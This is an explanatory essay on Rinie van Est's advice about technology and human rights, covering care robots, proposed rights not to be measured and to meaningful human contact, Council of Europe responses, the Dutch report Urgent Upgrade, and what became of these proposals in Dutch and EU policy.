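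Care robots show how one application can help and harm the same right. Users of My Spoon, a robot that helps people eat, said it gave them back their dignity because they could eat independently and in private. A machine that fed people without giving them any choice would take dignity away. Small design details also matter. Some older people in South Korea hated having a bowl right in front of their mouths, so the developers concentrated on a tabletop tray.

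The right to respect for private life also covers autonomy. The Japanese robot Robear can lift people out of bed without a human carer, which may help them to live independently. But programmers decide how strongly a robot that reminds people to take medicine will insist when someone refuses. If the robot also tracks the person's face or emotions, it raises data protection questions. And if the manufacturer can still control the robot after selling it, the owner's enjoyment of a possession is at stake.

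Van Est and Gerritsen include under family life the right to form and develop relationships with other people. Alice, a Dutch care robot, asks people whether they have been in touch with their relatives. Studies of Paro, a soft robotic seal, seem to suggest that it lifts the mood of nursing home residents and gets them talking to one another. But a vulnerable person might mistake a robot for a grandchild and lose interest in their real family. Van Est and Gerritsen conclude that robots need to suit the people who use them. They cite a European project that recommended that a robot announce what it is about to do and that the user be able to cancel the action or switch the robot off.

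### Two proposed rights

Van Est and Gerritsen found existing human rights a practical starting point but proposed two additions. One is the right not to be measured, analysed or coached, which follows the steps of the data loop so that a person could refuse at any step. It elaborates the right to respect for privacy, especially the "right to be let alone" that the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis set out in 1890. Van Est and Gerritsen do not oppose electronic coaches as such, since a wristband can help its wearer exercise more, but they worry about people who have no real choice, such as employees whose boss makes them wear one.

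The right to meaningful human contact builds on the right to respect for family life. Its wording recalls "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Van Est and Gerritsen accept factories that run without people, but they regard human contact as central to raising children and caring for the elderly. They cite research on the harm of solitary confinement and the effects of isolation in old age. The prison research applies only to extreme isolation, so it is little help in judging a nursing home where robots do the lifting and nurses have more time to talk.

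The case for a right to refuse measurement also rests on how politicians weigh interests. Shop owners had begun to track customers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals. When consumers worried about this, two members of the Dutch government replied in 2014 that people who did not want to be tracked should turn their phones off. Van Est and Gerritsen infer that tracking seemed to count for more than privacy. They describe this as one of many "mini debates", each about a particular application or incident, in which national security or economic interests mostly win. Each outcome may look reasonable on its own, but together they gradually dissolve privacy and anonymity, without anyone debating the combined effect or deciding to accept it.

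This explains how a democracy could lose something without choosing to. The claim that security and the economy *mostly* win is harder to assess, because the authors give a few examples but no count of outcomes. Courts have sometimes taken the broader view. In 2014, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that required telecom companies to retain data about their customers' communications.

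### Values for design, rights for the courtroom

Van Est also uses a broader list of public values, which Kool and colleagues drew up after the Dutch Senate asked about the ethics of digitisation. The middle column of the table below lists the issues they name, slightly shortened. The last column shows how far human rights treaties cover each value.

| Public value | Issues | Place in human rights treaties |
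|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Data protection, mental and spatial privacy, surveillance, use of data for new purposes | Right to respect for private life |
| Autonomy | Freedom of choice and expression, manipulation, paternalism | Mostly implied, though freedom of expression is explicit |
| Safety and security | Information security, identity fraud, physical safety | Explicit |
| Control over technology | Transparency of algorithms, responsibility, accountability, unpredictability | Implied |
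| Human dignity | Dehumanisation, treating people as instruments, loss of skills and social ties, unemployment | Explicit in the EU Charter and the Universal Declaration |
| Equity and equality | Discrimination, exclusion, unfair bias, stigmatisation | Right to equal treatment |
| Balances of power | Unfair competition, exploitation, shifting relations between consumers, businesses and government | Implied |

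Public values guide people who design technology or make policy, while rights give people claims that a court can enforce. If a city buys software to detect benefit fraud, its officials can consider the balance of power when they negotiate with the supplier, and insist on seeing how the software works. A resident whom the software wrongly flags can sue over discrimination but not over the balance of power. Values are therefore useful while the design is still open, and rights become useful later, when persuasion has failed.

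Rights also set a limit on trading one value for another, which is part of what value-driven innovation lacks. A government that interferes with private life has to justify itself under conditions that a court can check. But the European Convention on Human Rights lists national security, public safety and economic well-being among the permitted grounds for interference. The right itself therefore allows for the interests that prevail in Van Est's small debates, so recognising it does not settle how much weight they should get.

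People also have to notice a problem before they can invoke a right. For example, someone who does not know that a shop is tracking their phone cannot object to it. Van Est's answer is technological citizenship, which means being able to understand how technology affects one's life, handle it in practice, and take part in democratic decisions about it. Kool and colleagues similarly list public knowledge, skills and debate among the things Dutch governance needs to strengthen.

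### What the Council of Europe did with the proposal

Van Est and Gerritsen's main recommendation was that PACE call for a convention to safeguard human rights "in the robot age", as it had done for bioethics. They were more cautious about the two new rights, asking the Council of Europe to clarify how far the existing rights to privacy and family life include them.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) responded with Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, which its members adopted unanimously in April 2017. It proposes guidelines rather than a new convention, but it is bolder about new rights than the study is. The guidelines were to cover "the recognition of new rights", including the ability to refuse profiling, location tracking and manipulation by a "coach". Older and disabled people receiving care should be able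 to choose human contact over a robot. PACE also wanted every intelligent machine to remain under human control, so that people can withdraw any power they give it. Van Est and Gerritsen's recommendations do not include that demand.

PACE can only make recommendations, and the decision lay with the member governments. In October 2017 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe (2017), which represents them, agreed with the "general thrust" of the text but neither endorsed nor rejected the new rights. It referred mostly to existing or ongoing work, such as the modernisation of the Council's data protection convention, guidelines on big data and a 2010 recommendation on profiling. It "noted" the proposals about private life, profiling and tracking, and said that existing activities would address some of them. It also invited its human rights committee to consider, in 2018, PACE's concerns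 about care for the elderly.

The Council of Europe opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe (2026), it is the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It came seven years after Van Est and Gerritsen called for a convention, but this does not show that their call led to it, especially since PACE did not take up the call in 2017.

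The treaty contains, in general terms, much of what they asked for. It includes principles on human dignity and individual autonomy, equality, privacy and transparency, and requires legal remedies and risk assessment. It includes neither of the two rights they asked for and has no counterpart to Oviedo's Article 2. It also exempts activities that protect national security, one of the two interests they say usually prevail over privacy.

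The treaty's effect on companies varies between parties. States must address the risks from private firms, but they can either apply the treaty's principles to those firms or take other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the declarations made so far. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, and Ukraine will take other measures. The European Union will apply them through its AI Act, so this treaty about rights will affect European companies mainly through a law organised by risk.

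By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the Union is not a member state.

### Are new rights needed?

The ministers' reply suggests that better use of existing instruments would be enough. The Council of Europe's Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (2017) responded similarly in its *CDMSI comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102 (2017)*, referring PACE to earlier recommendations on internet freedom and on business and human rights. Those recommendations are not binding. But binding law has had some effect even in Van Est and Gerritsen's best example. They mention in a footnote that the Dutch data protection authority imposed penalty payments on a company that could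 not show that its Wi-Fi tracking in public spaces was necessary for a legitimate purpose.

Their study contains several replies to this objection. Data protection law usually does not apply when a system influences people without identifying them. A company can also obey every data protection rule and still interfere with someone's private life. And people can hardly challenge a decision they never see, such as when software filters out a job advertisement before it reaches them. These are real gaps, though lawmakers could close at least some of them by amending existing laws.

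The case for a right to human contact is stronger, because existing law seems to offer less protection. In its opinion on the draft recommendation, the legal committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2017) suggested that completely replacing human contact might breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids inhuman or degrading treatment. A care home could cut human contact drastically without coming close to that threshold.

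Both rights are vague, however. A census and a smart electricity meter both measure people, and Van Est and Gerritsen acknowledge that states rely on information to make policy. A right not to be measured would therefore need exceptions, but they do not draft any. They also do not say how much contact is "meaningful", or who must provide it when a care home cannot find staff. PACE's version is clearer because it gives a particular group of people a choice between a human and a robot, but it leaves out children, whom the study had also mentioned. A vague right can still be workable. The European Court of Human Rights regards "private life" as too broad to define exhaustively and has worked out its meaning case by case, though this takes years and depends on people who are willing to sue.

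Some harms fall on groups, which makes them hard to fight with individual rights. Kool and colleagues describe software that sends extra police to a neighbourhood. With more officers watching, the police record more offences, and the software then predicts more crime there. The whole neighbourhood suffers, but a resident might struggle to show a violation of any personal right. Van Est and Gerritsen describe a similar problem in American car insurance. The news organisation ProPublica found that some insurers charged much more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. The industry disputed this. Its refusal to release crucial data had hindered earlier investigations, so a single customer would have had little chance of proving discrimination.

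Van Est and Gerritsen answer that the interests of individuals add up to collective interests. This argument works for Wi-Fi tracking, since each person who escapes it reduces the total amount of tracking. It works less well for power, because someone who refuses to let a platform profile them does not make the platform any less dominant, and the company may still be able to guess a lot about them from people who agreed. Van Est's list of public values covers this problem better than his two rights do, because it includes the balance of power. But citizens cannot go to court to enforce that value, so legislators and regulators have to protect it.

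## What has he advised Dutch and EU policymakers, and what came of it?

Well before Van Est and Gerritsen wrote their study, Dutch senators had begun to doubt whether the country's institutions could protect such values. In September 2014 the Senate was debating privacy and the oversight of the intelligence services. The newspaper NRC had reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that one of these services had hacked internet forums. Arda Gerkens of the Socialist Party raised a broader subject, the Internet of Things, in which everyday objects collect data and exchange it online. Her motion asked the government to have the Rathenau Instituut investigate whether the Netherlands needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitisation. Senators from five other parties, including both governing parties, signed it.

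The Ministry of the Interior passed the question on a year later. Van Est, Linda Kool, Jelte Timmer and Lambèr Royakkers answered it in *Urgent Upgrade*, published in February 2017. They took the request for a committee as a sign of a deeper worry that existing laws and institutions could not cope with digitisation, and examined that worry first.

### Who deals with ethical questions

Kool and colleagues studied how the Netherlands had handled biotechnology, computing, animal experiments and medical research on people, and used this history to divide governance into four domains. The first is human rights, which provide standards for judging a technology. In the second, scientists identify and describe problems. In the third, companies, campaign groups and citizens debate the problems and make their own choices. In the fourth, politicians and officials put some of the problems on the agenda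 and turn some of those into policy, which regulators and review committees carry out.

Concern about the 1971 census led to a constitutional right to privacy in 1983, and later to laws on personal data and a regulator to enforce them. Such systems take decades to build. The first local committees to review medical research on people appeared in the 1970s, but the law that governs their work dates from 1998.

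The study then applied the map to digitisation, using reports and initiatives up to October 2016. Apart from privacy and security, most issues had reached the agenda but had not led to policy. Advisory bodies had warned politicians about autonomy, human dignity and control over technology, but ministries had done little in response. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the contact point for discrimination, did not mention the effects of technology in its strategic plan, and no established Dutch organisation campaigned on AI or robotics. Because this method shows who had published or announced something, but not how well anyone protected the public, it is better at finding neglect than success.

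### Five blind spots and five actions

The report grouped the gaps into five blind spots and proposed five actions. The actions do not match the blind spots one to one, because a single working group of ministries was to handle both policy coordination and fundamental rights. *Directed digitalisation* (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018) checked what had changed between January 2017 and June 2018, and the last column of the table gives its findings.

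| Blind spot in 2017 | Proposed action | Situation in mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning new ethical issues into policy, with coordination between ministries and debate in parliament | A working group of ministries to write a government vision, and regular debates in both houses | A working group and a national strategy exist, but incidents still drive policy |
| Protecting fundamental rights in a digital society | The same working group explores these rights and follows the Council of Europe's work | Ministries are studying algorithms and democracy, but pay little attention to facial recognition |
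| Strengthening regulators and their cooperation | Regulators explore what their mandates allow and agree on who does what | Several regulators have more money, wider mandates and new partnerships |
| New responsibilities for technology companies | A "Digitisation Agreement" between companies, government and civil society | Companies have prepared for the new EU privacy law, but seldom act unprompted on other issues |
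| Strengthening critical voices, public knowledge and debate | A national debate, with support for campaign groups and digital skills through the Agreement | A referendum, lawsuits and the media have broadened the debate |

The Digitisation Agreement was modelled on the Dutch Energy Agreement, in which more than forty parties had committed to reducing energy consumption. Companies would accept a duty of care for human rights and work it out in codes of conduct. The government would look for ways to strengthen citizens who oppose companies, for example through class actions. Kool and colleagues argued that companies would benefit too. For example, the Senate had blocked two bills on smart energy meters, partly over privacy, which considerably delayed the meters' introduction.

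Their advice on buying software was more practical. Governments can write transparency requirements into the contract, so that regulators can later test the system against them. Schools, hospitals and courts increasingly depend on privately owned systems that regulators often lack the information to check. This approach requires neither a new law nor voluntary action by companies.

The authors advised against the committee that Gerkens had asked about. Dutch governments had used committees to prepare constitutional changes, give advice, organise public debates and review experiments, and digitisation called for action in all these areas. But the authors feared that politicians and companies would "park" the issues with a committee and wait for its conclusions. They also said their own study had already done much of the committee's groundwork. A short message to parliament, the Rathenau Instituut's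 *Acties voor een verantwoorde digitale samenleving* ("Actions for a responsible digital society"), made the same case more plainly: people had regularly updated their apps and software but forgotten to update society.

The senators had, in effect, asked the institute whether the country needed a rival to it, since advising on the ethics of technology is part of its own job. This does not make its answer wrong, and most participants at a government conference some years earlier had also seen no benefit in a national council for ethics and biotechnology. But a working group of officials is weaker than an independent committee in one respect, because it answers to the ministries whose neglect it is supposed to correct.

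### What the 2018 check found

The cabinet published its first overarching digitalisation strategy in June 2018 and set up the working group around the same time. Kool, Dujso and Van Est welcomed both, but noted that fundamental rights and ethics were the last section of the strategy and warned that these could "literally be an afterthought". Their first new recommendation was therefore to invest in value-driven innovation in fields such as health care, energy and transport. They also wanted an agenda that anticipates problems. For instance, shops and public authorities could already use facial recognition, but the government had no policy agenda for it.

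The other recommendations were revised versions of the earlier ones. Regulators should get further investment, and citizens should have more say, with attention to the limits of what people can manage on their own. A call for companies to practise "socially responsible digitalisation" replaced the separate proposal for a Digitisation Agreement. This is a weaker demand, because a company that ignores it breaks no promise.

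Kool and colleagues concluded that government and many others had started to act on the message of *Urgent Upgrade*, but their own evidence points at least as strongly to other causes. The EU's privacy law, adopted in 2016 before the report appeared, accounts for much of the regulators' new power and the companies' new diligence. Cambridge Analytica and the alleged Russian interference in the American election made manipulation a public issue. Five students forced the referendum on the intelligence services. Kool and colleagues also described government policy as mostly a reaction to incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was following their plan.

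### Progress without control

Three years later the institute took stock again in *De stand van digitaal Nederland* ("The state of the digital Netherlands"; Kool, Hamer and colleagues, 2021), which covered eight areas, including education, health care and public administration. Van Est was one of eleven authors, so the findings are the institute's more than his. The institute found plenty of activity, including a government action plan for AI, a policy letter on AI and human rights, ethics codes, and agreements on sharing data, but judged it insufficient. Digital networks had hardly become safer, and many parties agreed that self-regulation had done too little against disinformation. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had badly damaged trust in government systems.

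In 2017 the main complaint was that policy did not address issues other than privacy and security. By 2021 it addressed more of them, but officials tended to reduce them to technical questions, such as whether a system protects personal data or contains bias. Adaptive learning software, for example, which adjusts lessons to each pupil, may pass every test for privacy and discrimination and still change how teachers teach and how the class interacts. It also seems to help the strongest pupils most. The paper called for parliament to debate whether people want such changes. This is close to Van Est's objection to policy that considers only risk.

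They also questioned whether some AI worked, writing that nobody had proved it could predict whether an applicant would succeed in a job or whether someone would commit fraud. If the benefit is unproven, a government has little reason to accept the risk. AI has improved greatly since 2021, but that does not show that a particular system can predict fraud, so it still makes sense to demand evidence.

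The review identified a gap in parliament's control over AI in government. The police use software called the Criminality Anticipation System to predict where crime will occur. Because existing laws on police data and privacy cover its use, no minister had to submit a bill, and members of parliament never explicitly assessed whether it was lawful or workable. The review proposed writing important systems into law so that parliament can examine them beforehand, and evaluating them again once they are in use. It also proposed giving teachers, doctors and police officers more say.

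Dependence on foreign suppliers had meanwhile become a separate concern. In a 2021 expert paper from the Rathenau Instituut, Van Est and a colleague described growing unease about non-European technology, citing the tensions over Huawei's 5G equipment. The 2021 review gave a reason for this unease unrelated to espionage: a supplier can change its terms or services unilaterally, as the British government found when Google and Apple temporarily blocked its coronavirus app. Van Est and fourteen colleagues addressed the same dependence in their 2026 policy paper for the new cabinet.

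### From ethics codes to European law

Most of this advice went to Dutch policymakers, though much of the relevant law comes from the EU. Van Est addressed European AI policy most directly in an article for a Dutch digital summit in March 2019. Companies, professional associations and expert groups had just produced many ethics codes for AI. *This is how we put AI into practice based on European values* (de Jong, Kool and van Est, 2019) compared a number of these codes and found broad agreement on values such as human dignity, autonomy and justice, which European human rights law already protects. The codes often left out unequal power. The article treated this as a serious omission, because AI systems make or prepare decisions, and somebody has to determine who may make them.

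They gave several reasons why codes are not enough. An AI product usually passes through a chain of companies, so it is unclear whose code applies when the codes differ and who would supervise them. Nobody can enforce a code as a court enforces a law, and no democratic process has approved it. Having so many codes could also suggest that no law covered AI, when privacy law, consumer law and human rights already applied. Some platforms had exploited that impression by dismissing existing law as obsolete. The European Court of Justice rejected such an argument when it ruled that Uber provides a transport service, which left member states free to regulate it as one.

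De Jong, Kool and Van Est therefore wanted legislation and common standards as the basis. They also wanted governments to build public values into innovation policy and experiments. Regulators can attach conditions on privacy, security and transparency to temporary permits for trials. Britain had drawn up cybersecurity standards for self-driving cars early on, and Germany had written ethical guidelines for them. In the Netherlands, Amsterdam and Eindhoven had called for national rules on data from sensors in public spaces, and a guide followed. De Jong, Kool and Van Est called for investment in work on revenue models and law as well as technology, but did not name a budget.

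The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, meets the central demand because it is binding and the elected European Parliament helped to write it. It gives separate duties to the companies that develop, import, distribute and use a system, which settles whose rules apply along the chain. Member states have to set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision, much as the article suggested. Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain uses of AI, including the use of software to read employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes.

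Rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. The 2019 article had not anticipated them, since it assumed that most AI specialises in a single skill. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The article had called for laws and standards together, and the proposed delay shows how much the laws depend on the standards.

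The Act goes less far on power and purpose than they wanted. The EU deals with the market power of large platforms mainly in a separate law, the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act requires companies to show that a high-risk system meets safety and rights requirements, but not that it helps to solve a social problem. The 2021 review had also found weak points in the first draft. For example, the draft required people who make deepfakes to label them, but a label does little to help the victim of a fake nude image. The final law kept the labelling duty.

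The article probably did not influence the Act. De Jong and colleagues wrote for a Dutch audience and reported that the Commission had promised an ethical and legal framework for AI in April 2018, almost a year earlier.

### What can the advice take credit for?

The evidence that van Est influenced policy is stronger in the Netherlands. In his 2025 talk for UNCTAD, he linked the first blind spot to three new institutions: a standing committee for digital affairs in the House of Representatives (2021), the first state secretary for digitisation (2022), and a Senate committee (2024). His slides present them as examples of stronger institutions but do not explicitly claim that his advice produced them. None of the three is the ethics committee that Gerkens had in mind. The two parliamentary committees are made up of politicians who scrutinise the government, not experts who advise it.

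The House committee has the best documented origins. In June 2019 the House adopted a motion by Kees Verhoeven and others for an inquiry into how it could get a firmer grip on digitisation. A temporary committee of seven members then spent almost a year on the question. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Update vereist* (2020) ("Update required"), recommended the standing committee, which the House set up after the 2021 election.

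The members reached much the same diagnosis as *Urgent Upgrade*. In October 2019 the cabinet had sent the House three letters about AI on one day, and three committees dealt with them separately. The interior minister said that the economics ministry was there to use the opportunities and the interior ministry to name the risks. When the House debated cameras that read number plates, it concentrated on how long the police could keep the records and overlooked whether the technology was desirable. The House also tended to ask the cabinet for studies and action plans, and did little to steer regulation itself.

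The institute clearly contributed to this inquiry. Members took their division of technology into physical, biological and sociocultural domains from *Urgent Upgrade*, which they credited. They also commissioned the institute to compare how other parliaments organise their work on digitisation, although Van Est did not co-write that study. Their explanation of AI matches the 2019 article by De Jong, Kool and Van Est almost sentence for sentence, without crediting it, and both texts misspell the name of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as "Taj". The passage must have come from the article or from a closely related text by the institute.

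This shows that the institute gave members words and information, as parliamentary TA is meant to do. They might still have acted without it. Verhoeven had written a policy memorandum on the security of connected devices in 2016, before *Urgent Upgrade* appeared. Researchers from two universities also studied the House's record for the inquiry, and the Tweede Kamer report relies heavily on their findings. *Urgent Upgrade* recommended regular debates, preferably in a setting wider than a single committee. The standing committee is a reasonable way to organise such debates, but the members designed it themselves.

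The link with the state secretary is weaker. Kool and colleagues had proposed a working group of ministries, while the liberal party D66 wanted a minister for economics, technology and privacy. *Urgent Upgrade* mentions D66's proposal, which therefore predates the report. Alexandra van Huffelen, who became state secretary in January 2022, belongs to D66. By then the childcare benefits scandal had also brought down a cabinet and made government data systems a major political issue. These are more direct explanations for the new post than advice from five years earlier.

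Van Est's slides give only the year for the Senate committee. The committee fits the 2017 proposal for regular debate in both houses, and Gerkens had raised the question in the Senate ten years earlier. But by 2024 senators also had a working example in the House, and the sequence of events alone cannot show whether they followed the proposal or that example.
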